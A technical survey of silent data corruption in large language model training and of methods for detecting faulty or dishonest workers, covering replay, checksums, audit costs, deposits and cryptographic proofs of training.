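Google expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two, according to its first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023). *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. At ByteDance, Lei, Zheng and colleagues counted 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026), equivalent to about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

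These counts depend on how hard each developer looked. Meta's figure covers only interruptions, and only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure. Without a special detector, ByteDance would have noticed about one incident every seven weeks.

Testing chips before training misses many faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many faults occur only with particular data in a particular part of the chip.

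### What faulty machines did to real training

Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. Their software ensured that healthy machines produced bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference came from a fault.

One experiment copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step, to measure the error from a single step. On the worst machine, the error reached 5.1% of the gradient's length. Without this copying, the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from the healthy model's, yet the training loss looked the same. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps.

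They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on question-answering tasks. Most faulty machines produced a model about as good as the healthy machine's, and the two models' answers differed no more than they would after a change in data order. But on one task, the loss on one machine jumped shortly before the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 91% right.

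Each of these machines trained its model alone. In a cluster, averaging would dilute a small error, so the usual effect would probably be even harder to notice.

### Replaying steps that look suspicious

Google's later report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the clearest case of replay in a very large run. Google trained the models on several groups of 8,960 accelerators each, with a central program that could see the state of the whole system. The check works as follows:

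1. The system monitors training metrics. If they look suspicious after a step, it repeats the step immediately.
2. Every accelerator computes checksums of its intermediate results. Training is deterministic, so a healthy accelerator that receives the same inputs produces the same checksums again.
3. The system compares the checksums to find where the results first diverge, and removes the faulty accelerator.

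Google replayed about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of these replays confirmed a hardware fault. At those rates, a run of 100,000 steps would have about 250 replays and 15 confirmed faults. Most alarms were false, but each replay takes only one step. In earlier runs, it could take engineers many hours to find a faulty machine, and they then had to repeat many steps. With the new method, they found faulty machines within minutes.

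The report doesn't specify which metrics trigger a replay or how many faults those metrics miss. The loss alone would be a poor trigger, since it looked normal on most of the faulty machines that Ma and colleagues tested.

A replay on the same chip also misses a fault that produces the same wrong number twice. More often, the fault does not recur when the work is replayed. When Zheng and colleagues repeatedly replayed the work that had exposed each defective GPU, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. If a wrong result was recorded, engineers can easily recognize it by recomputing it on a healthy machine, however rare the fault. Otherwise, they have to wait for the fault to recur. For a fault that appears in 0.01% of replays, Zheng and colleagues estimate that the older diagnostic method takes about as much computation as training three complete models.

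The SDCHunter system splits the training cluster into two halves after an anomaly and gives both the same batch. It hashes the values that pass between groups of layers, which adds 3% to the running time, and compares the two halves' hashes to find the first difference. Engineers can then remove the affected group of machines and resume training. Offline, SDCHunter replays the step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and compares every intermediate result until it finds the defective GPU. ByteDance has used it to resolve 40 incidents, and diagnosis now takes less than an hour instead of days.

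The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar approach from another developer. Any step of the training run, which used tens of thousands of accelerators, could be repeated with an identical loss. The system checked for silent corruption while accelerators were idle, but the report does not give the number of faults found.

### AEGIS: checksums first, replay later

Lei and colleagues designed AEGIS to catch errors that don't show up in the metrics. During training, it runs quick tests on individual operations. If a result looks suspicious, it saves a small part of the data and repeats the computation on it later, while the GPU is waiting for other GPUs.

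One test uses checksums to verify matrix multiplication. Suppose a row of matrix A is (1, 2), and matrix B has the rows (3, 4) and (5, 6). The product is (13, 16), which adds up to 29. The row sums of B, 7 and 11, give the same total, because 1 · 7 + 2 · 11 = 29. If the GPU returns (13, 20), the total is 33 and the test detects the error. For large matrices, the test takes far less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication.

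Ma and colleagues had tried such checksums without reliable results. One difficulty is that training often uses 16-bit numbers, whose rounding errors can hide a fault. AEGIS avoids this by computing the checksum from the 32-bit sums inside the GPU, before the GPU rounds them. In tests with artificial faults, errors had to be about 10,000 times as large for the 16-bit version to detect them at a similar rate. If the checksums differ by more than a threshold, AEGIS saves the row of A with the largest difference and the matching row of the result. It later recomputes the result row and reports a fault only if the bits differ from the saved ones.

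The other test needs no additional runs because it uses work that the training program already repeats. Many programs save memory through activation recomputation, which discards intermediate results from the forward pass (the computation from the inputs to the loss) and recomputes them when they are needed for the gradient. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the original and recomputed results, and any difference is an error. This test found 12 of the 18 incidents.

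AEGIS slowed training by 0.86% in production jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. To keep the slowdown that low, it computed the multiplication checksums for only a sample of operations. In separate tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, it slowed training by at most 2.6% with every checksum switched on.

Lei and colleagues also ran AEGIS ten times on each of eight machines with known faults. It detected all eight, while the manufacturer's tests found two. This comparison is biased towards AEGIS, because all eight GPUs had passed stress tests before they entered the cluster. In production, other checks later found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed, in a part of the model that it did not cover. There may be more faults that neither AEGIS nor these checks found.

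### Running every operation twice

AEGIS uses quick tests to select what to repeat. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead repeats every operation. It uses activation recomputation as the second copy wherever possible, and schedules the remaining repeats for times when the GPU's arithmetic units would otherwise wait for data from other machines.

The main constraint is memory, since the GPU has to keep an operation's inputs until it repeats the operation. A planning program measures the idle periods in advance and schedules the repeats in them. If memory runs short, it has the GPU repeat the shortest operations immediately.

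On clusters of NVIDIA H200 GPUs, SpareTrain slowed the training of three large language models by 3% to 14%. It was 12% to 35% faster than running everything twice. Park and colleagues claim complete detection but report no measured detection rate. The claim seems too strong if both copies run on the same GPU, because a defect that causes the same error in both would go undetected.

### Recomputing a step after a warning sign

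Smaller experiments have tested which signals should trigger a replay. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, monitor how far the optimizer moves the weights. They divide the weights into groups, compute the typical size of the update in each group, and call the largest of these values R. The program repeats a step if

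|R(t) − R(t−1)| > μ / (α · √ΔG)

Here μ is the average change in R early in training, α sets the sensitivity, and ΔG is the increase in the gradient's length since the previous step. A sudden increase in that length therefore lowers the threshold.

Altenbernd and colleagues trained three models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU and flipped bits in its multiplications about once every 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the faults had set the models back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps. With recomputation, all three reached the same loss as they did without faults, and the detector added about 1% to the running time. The method is meant to catch only harmful updates, so it lets small errors through.

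In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into different parts of small language models. Faults in the queries and keys, the values that determine how strongly tokens influence one another, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. TrainSDC therefore always computes the queries and keys twice.

For other parts of the forward pass, it measures how much the size of the values changes across selected layers. It replays the step if one worker's measurement differs clearly from the rest. It temporarily multiplies the gradients by 2¹⁵ instead of trying to detect faults in their computation, because a flipped bit is then more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it.

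On six A100 GPUs, TrainSDC detected 71% of the injected forward faults in a model with a billion weights and 63% in one with 0.6 billion. The rates were 43% and 41% for faults that changed ten numbers, and 86% and 78% for faults that changed 100,000. TrainSDC raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. Despite the missed faults, both models ended close to their fault-free versions. Xia and colleagues also measured the overhead of Altenbernd and colleagues' method at 11% to 12%, far above the original 1%, so the overhead seems to depend heavily on the setup.

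| Method | What it recomputes | Largest reported test | Detection | Overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's replay | Steps with suspicious metrics | Several groups of 8,960 accelerators | 6% of replays confirmed a fault, misses unknown | 0.25% of steps repeated |
| SDCHunter | Steps after an anomaly | ByteDance's production clusters | 40 incidents resolved, misses unknown | 3% in the first phase |
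| AEGIS | Suspicious operations | About 10,000 GPUs | 18 incidents, and 8 of 8 known faulty machines | 0.86% |
| SpareTrain | Every operation | H200 clusters | Not measured | 3% to 14% |
| Monitoring the update size | Steps with a sudden jump | One GPU | Prevented the measured damage from injected faults | About 1% |
| TrainSDC | Queries and keys always, whole steps after an alarm | Six GPUs | 71% and 63% of injected forward faults | 1.7% and 6.8% |

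### Broken machines and dishonest ones

Part of this engineering is just as useful against a hostile worker. Zheng and colleagues found that deterministic training changed the time per step by no more than 0.01%, so an operator with identical chips can make runs comparable bit for bit with almost no slowdown. The methods for removing a suspect machine and quickly resuming training also work whatever the cause of the error.

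The triggers are much less useful against an attacker. Many hardware errors go unnoticed in the metrics even though nobody is hiding them. An attacker can compute its loss and gradient norm before submitting the gradient, and adjust its manipulation until both look normal. An operator that replays only suspicious steps would never check such an attacker, so some replays would have to be random.

A broken chip also keeps failing. All the faulty GPUs that Lei and colleagues identified produced errors again, so a detector that missed one error could catch a later one. A saboteur can stop after a few steps, so the fact that AEGIS caught eight out of eight machines in repeated runs is weak evidence of how likely it is to catch an attacker who cheats once.

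The checksums protect only against accidents. In the multiplication above, a dishonest worker could return (14, 15) instead of (13, 16), and the total would still be 29. The fingerprints in AEGIS and TrainSDC are also easy to forge, because their designers chose them for speed. A cryptographic hash would prevent this kind of manipulation, but a worker could still report the hash of a correct gradient and send a different one, so the operator has to compute the hash from the gradient it receives.

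It also matters which machine does the second computation. AEGIS and TrainSDC repeat operations on the suspected GPU, which works if a fault is intermittent. But somebody who controls that machine can use the same poisoned batch both times, or skip the repetition and report a match. Ma and colleagues ran every comparison on the healthy machine so that a fault could not corrupt it. An operator who suspects a worker of lying has even more reason to keep the comparison off that worker's machine. Both Altenbernd and colleagues and Xia and colleagues switched off their injected faults during the replay, so their experiments don't test this problem.

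Ma and colleagues propose, but have not built, a check that would suit both faulty hardware and dishonest workers. At every step, a "shadow" worker repeats another worker's share of the computation, and the operator compares the two gradients. With 1,000 workers, this adds 0.1% to the computation and checks each worker about once every 1,000 steps. If the concern is faulty hardware, the shadow worker can start at the same time as the others. Against a dishonest worker, the operator should wait until all gradients have arrived before choosing at random which worker to check, and the shadow machine must be outside the attacker's control. The operator must then either wait for the shadow worker, which nearly doubles the step time, or update the weights before knowing whether the gradient was correct.

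## What a given chance of detection costs

Replaying 1% of a training run adds about 1% to the arithmetic, but the total overhead can be far higher. Both sides may have to compute more slowly so that their results are comparable. The provider also has to store checkpoints and send them to the verifier, and false alarms waste work that was done honestly.

### Where the costs arise

Each verifier repeats every unit selected for the audit, so the repeated computation grows with the audit fraction times the number of verifiers. If v verifiers each replay a share p of the run, and reproducible arithmetic makes every step take a share r longer, the total computation is

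(1 + r) · (1 + v · p)

times that of an ordinary run. Five verifiers who each replay 5% add 25% if r is zero. The slowdown r often matters more than the audit, because it affects every step, checked or not. With the slowdown of around 60% that Arun and colleagues give as a round figure for RepOps on an A100, a 1% audit by one verifier adds about 62%, nearly all of it from the slower arithmetic. On identical chips, fixed-order kernels can make r almost zero. A tolerance like OVIG's leaves the provider's arithmetic unchanged.

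The formula assumes that the verifier replays whole intervals. If it selects single steps instead, it does extra work, because it has to start from the last checkpoint before each selected step. In a test of *ReplayAudit* on a language model with 7 billion weights, the verifier had replayed 34 steps by the time it stopped, but only seven selected steps had passed. The extra work grows quickly with longer intervals. If a verifier selects 1% of all steps this way and the stride is 1,000, it has to repeat about 90% of the run, because nearly every interval contains a selected step close to its end.

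*OPEN-1B* gives a procedure for replaying one step of a distributed run on a single device, so a verifier doesn't necessarily need a cluster. The device computes each original worker's gradients in turn and adds them in the same order as the cluster did. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, so a step that 1,000 equally fast devices shared takes one of them roughly 1,000 times as long. The device must also have enough memory for the model.

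Storage depends on checkpoint size and how many checkpoints the provider keeps. To open an interval, the provider sends the checkpoints at both ends, so each verifier receives about 2p times the stored data. If the comparison is bit-exact, the verifier needs only the starting checkpoint and a hash of the final one, which halves the transfer.

### A million steps of fine-tuning

Su and colleagues give the most detailed estimate of the computation a replay audit requires. They trained 24.9 million weights of Qwen3-4B using stochastic gradient descent without optimizer state. They then used measurements on an RTX 4090 to calculate the computation needed to audit a million-step run with five verifiers. The table shows total computation as a multiple of the unverified run's.

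| Stride | 1% audit | 5% audit | 10% audit | 15% audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.2 | 16.5 | 26.8 | 37.1 |
| 100 | 1.100 | 1.289 | 1.526 | 1.764 |
| 500 | 1.042 | 1.167 | 1.322 | 1.478 |
| 2,000 | 1.031 | 1.143 | 1.284 | 1.424 |

The stride makes such a difference because each checkpoint and each opened interval adds a fixed amount of time. Going by the figures, unverified training takes about 33 hours, and at a stride of 1, committing to checkpoints would add five times that to the provider's time. Each verifier needs almost five seconds to open an interval, which includes loading the checkpoints, checking the hashes and comparing gradients, but only 0.06 seconds to replay a step. Opening intervals therefore takes up about 99% of the verifiers' time at a stride of 1 and about 4% at a stride of 2,000.

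At a stride of 2,000, the 5% audit adds 14.3%, below the 25% that the simple formula gives. The figures imply that a verifier replays a step in slightly more than half the time the original took. A client whose verifiers are no faster than the provider should therefore plan for 25%.

The longer stride also reduces storage from 90.6 TiB (about 100 TB) to 46.5 GiB (50 GB). At a 5% audit, each verifier receives 4.53 GiB of data instead of 8.83 TiB. By the same accounting, the rounding log of Srivastava and colleagues would require 1,149 times as much storage and transfer and 4.75 times as much verification overhead.

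These totals leave out false alarms. Su and colleagues measured the 0.055% average false rejection rate mentioned earlier at a stride of 1. If the rate were the same at a stride of 2,000, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 intervals 1.4% of the time. A client that rejected the whole job after one failure would then waste 1.4% of the training on average. Repeating only the disputed interval would take 0.2% of the run and would rarely be necessary. At a stride of 1, a 5% audit checks 50,000 intervals and would produce more than 25 false alarms on average, so nearly every honest provider would fail unless the client tolerated some failed checks.

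### What the deposit covers

A higher audit fraction allows a smaller deposit, because a cheater is more likely to lose it. At a stride of 2,000, the required deposit is $2,436 at an audit fraction of 1%, $493 at 5% and $256 at 10%. Su and colleagues consider auditing 5% or 10% practical for their task at this stride.

Each deposit is about $24 divided by the audit fraction, plus the cost of the committee. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, this corresponds to a provider that gains about $24 by falsifying a single interval. That may be realistic for an ordinary shortcut in a small job. But if a backdoor is worth $1 million to the provider, the deposit has to be about $9 million at a 10% audit fraction.

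At a stride of 1, more auditing can even raise the deposit, from $714 at a 10% audit rate to $868 at 15%, because the deposit must also cover the verifiers' work.

A deposit doesn't make detection more likely, however large it is. The run has 500 intervals at a stride of 2,000, and a 5% audit opens 25 of them. If one interval is false, the verifiers have a 5% chance of selecting it.

### When a second full run is cheaper

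All five verifiers in OVIG replay the same intervals. The additional four protect the verdict against up to two dishonest verifiers, but they do not make the audit more likely to include a false interval.

The committee's verifiers could instead each draw their own 5% sample. For the same amount of replay, at least one would then select a given false interval 23% of the time. If two of them were dishonest and reported nothing, the chance that an honest verifier would select it would still be 14%. Because each alarm would come from only one verifier, the others would have to replay the disputed interval before the client acted on it.

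If all five members of a committee replay the same sample, together they repeat more than one whole training run once the audit fraction exceeds 20%. With the faster replay in Su and colleagues' figures, the threshold is about 36%. A client who wants at least an even chance of catching a single false interval would need an audit fraction of 50%. That client would do better to pay a second provider to repeat the whole job and to settle any disagreement through a referee, as in Verde.

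### A model with a trillion weights

A large model can need far more storage than Su and colleagues' 50 GB archive, because they trained few weights and used an optimizer with no state. When training uses Adam in 32-bit numbers, a checkpoint stores four bytes for each weight and eight for its two running averages, so one checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights is 12 TB. The table shows the storage for a run of 100,000 steps. Its last column gives the smallest possible audit, which is one interval.

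| Stride | Checkpoints | Storage | Smallest audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,200,000 TB | 0.001% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 12,000 TB | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,200 TB | 1% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 600 TB | 2% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 120 TB | 10% |

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes 81 TB as modest compared with the storage that large clusters already have. By that standard, a stride of 1 is infeasible, and even a stride of 1,000 requires a large archive. Both ends of one interval total 24 TB, which takes about half an hour to send at 100 gigabits per second. A 5% audit by five verifiers at a stride of 1,000 requires 25 such transfers, or 600 TB.

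Saving checkpoints can also slow training. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues) found that saving after every step made each step take 28% longer in a simulation of Llama 3 405B. The paper cites earlier work at Meta that saved every 30 minutes, which is every 256 to 512 steps at this model's pace. Developers already save that often to recover from failures, so an auditor who accepts a stride of a few hundred steps adds little to the training time. The additional expense comes from storing all the checkpoints until the audit.

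The Checkmate system avoids the slowdown by having network switches copy the averaged gradients to a separate group of CPU machines. These machines apply the same updates, so they always hold the current weights and optimizer state. On a testbed with 12 GPU machines and four CPU machines, Checkmate produced a checkpoint at every step with virtually no loss of training speed. An auditor would still need an archive of old states, but an operator could use the current copy to recheck a worker immediately.

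An operator who rechecks single gradients needs much less storage, because this check uses only the weights, which take 2 TB in a 16-bit format. Keeping the weights from the last 100 steps takes 200 TB, and the operator can delete each copy once the time for choosing and repeating a worker-step has passed.

The size of the archive gives an outside auditor a strong reason to choose a stride of 1,000 or more. At a fixed audit fraction, a longer stride does not change the chance of catching randomly scattered wrong steps. Replaying 1% of 100,000 steps catches at least one of 300 such steps 95% of the time, whether the sample is one interval of 1,000 steps or ten of 100. But an attacker can put more wrong steps into a longer interval, and a comparison with a tolerance has to allow larger differences. Su and colleagues recommend the longest stride that keeps both the false rejection rate and the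 effect of an adaptive attack below chosen limits. Nobody has measured that stride for a model with a trillion weights. Bit-exact arithmetic avoids the growing tolerance, so it becomes more valuable as models grow.

### The schemes on one scale

The next table compares the schemes on three tasks: catching a worker that is always wrong, catching at least one of 300 wrong steps scattered at random, and catching a single wrong step. It assumes a run of a million steps, a replay stride of 2,000, and an attacker who can't predict what will be checked. It also assumes that each check recognizes a wrong result and that an honest machine repeats the work. All detection figures are calculated.

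| Scheme | Always wrong | 300 scattered steps | One wrong step | Overhead | Basis of the overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full duplication | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100%, or about 220% with RepOps | Calculated, using a measured slowdown for RepOps |
| Random duplication of 1% | Over 99.99% | 95% | 1% | 1% | Calculated |
| Replay of 1% by one verifier | Over 99.99% | 95% | 1% | About 1% | Calculated |
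| Replay of 1% by five verifiers | Over 99.99% | 95% | 1% | 3.1% | Calculated from measured parts |
| Replay of 5% by five verifiers | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 5% | 14.3% | Calculated from measured parts |
| Sketches with 1% replay | Over 99.99% | 95% | 1% | Up to 19% more time | Measured on two GPUs |

All the schemes that repeat 1% have the same chance of catching each kind of error, but those that use more resources have other advantages. Five verifiers make the verdict harder to corrupt. With Liu and Sharma's sketches, a verifier can check a certificate without repeating any training, and the trainer does not have to archive every state. Their row assumes that a wrong update changes the sketch or the optimizer state, and that the trainer cannot tamper with the program that makes the certificate.

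The overheads for random duplication and for one verifier assume identical chips, so that r is almost zero. They also omit storage, which random duplication hardly needs because it uses the current weights. An operator can therefore check its own workers with about 1% overhead, while an outside auditor also needs the archive and the transfers to reach the same detection probability. The fault detectors described earlier can add even less overhead, but an attacker can avoid triggering most of them.

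A client can also save computation by repeating only part of each step. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a scheme that lets the client verify blocks of layers separately. To detect poisoned data, the paper recommends checking only the first block, which receives the input, at every step. If a model has ten equal blocks, this repeats about a tenth of the work. It would reveal undeclared examples in a batch, since the whole batch passes through the first block. But a provider could compute that block honestly and falsify the gradients in a later one, so this saving depends on knowing how the provider will cheat.

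### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof can cover every step without a second training run or an honest second provider. The verifier can check the proof very quickly, but producing it takes an enormous amount of computation. Besides the factor of ten thousand mentioned earlier, Arun and colleagues cite a proof of a single training step that took about 15 minutes. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years.

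Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the overhead of generating proofs. Most proof systems do exact arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a prime, while GPUs are fastest with short floating-point numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value, not just the inputs and the result. For one step of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights, the proof program allocated about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. It fitted on an 80 GB GPU only because it processed one layer at a time.

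That example used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model fixed. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one such step took 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A more recent system reportedly takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but the settings are not directly comparable. At a factor of 1,000, proving a random 0.1% of the steps would take as much computation as the whole training run and would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a single wrong step.

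Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues nevertheless claim that their proposed design could verify the training of very large models with single-digit percentage overhead. They compare this with an earlier estimate of about 500,000 times the cost of training. Their design reduces overhead by proving only part of the computation. The trainer publishes hashes of selected intermediate results during training, and devices the auditor trusts record the traffic between machines. The auditor later selects a step, and the trainer repeats it on GPUs. The trainer then proves, for a random sample of the step's operations, that the numbers match both the published hashes and the recorded traffic.

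The estimated overhead for a model with 405 billion weights is 2% to 10%. Deterministic arithmetic accounts for 1.6% to 8.2%, a range taken from a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. Hashing is expected to add 0.5% to 1.5%, but this assumes a better program than the one tested, which added 1.6% to 3.3%. If engineers also divide the arithmetic inside each layer among several GPUs, the available deterministic settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. A special program to avoid this loss has been proposed but not yet built.

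The estimate covers only the trainer's overhead during training and leaves out the work of producing the proofs, so it isn't comparable with the factor of ten thousand, which is the overhead of proving the computation itself. The 2% to 10% overhead would prepare a run for audits, but the chance of catching one wrong step would still depend on how many steps the auditor selects. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, so the estimate is an engineering forecast with measurements for some of its parts.
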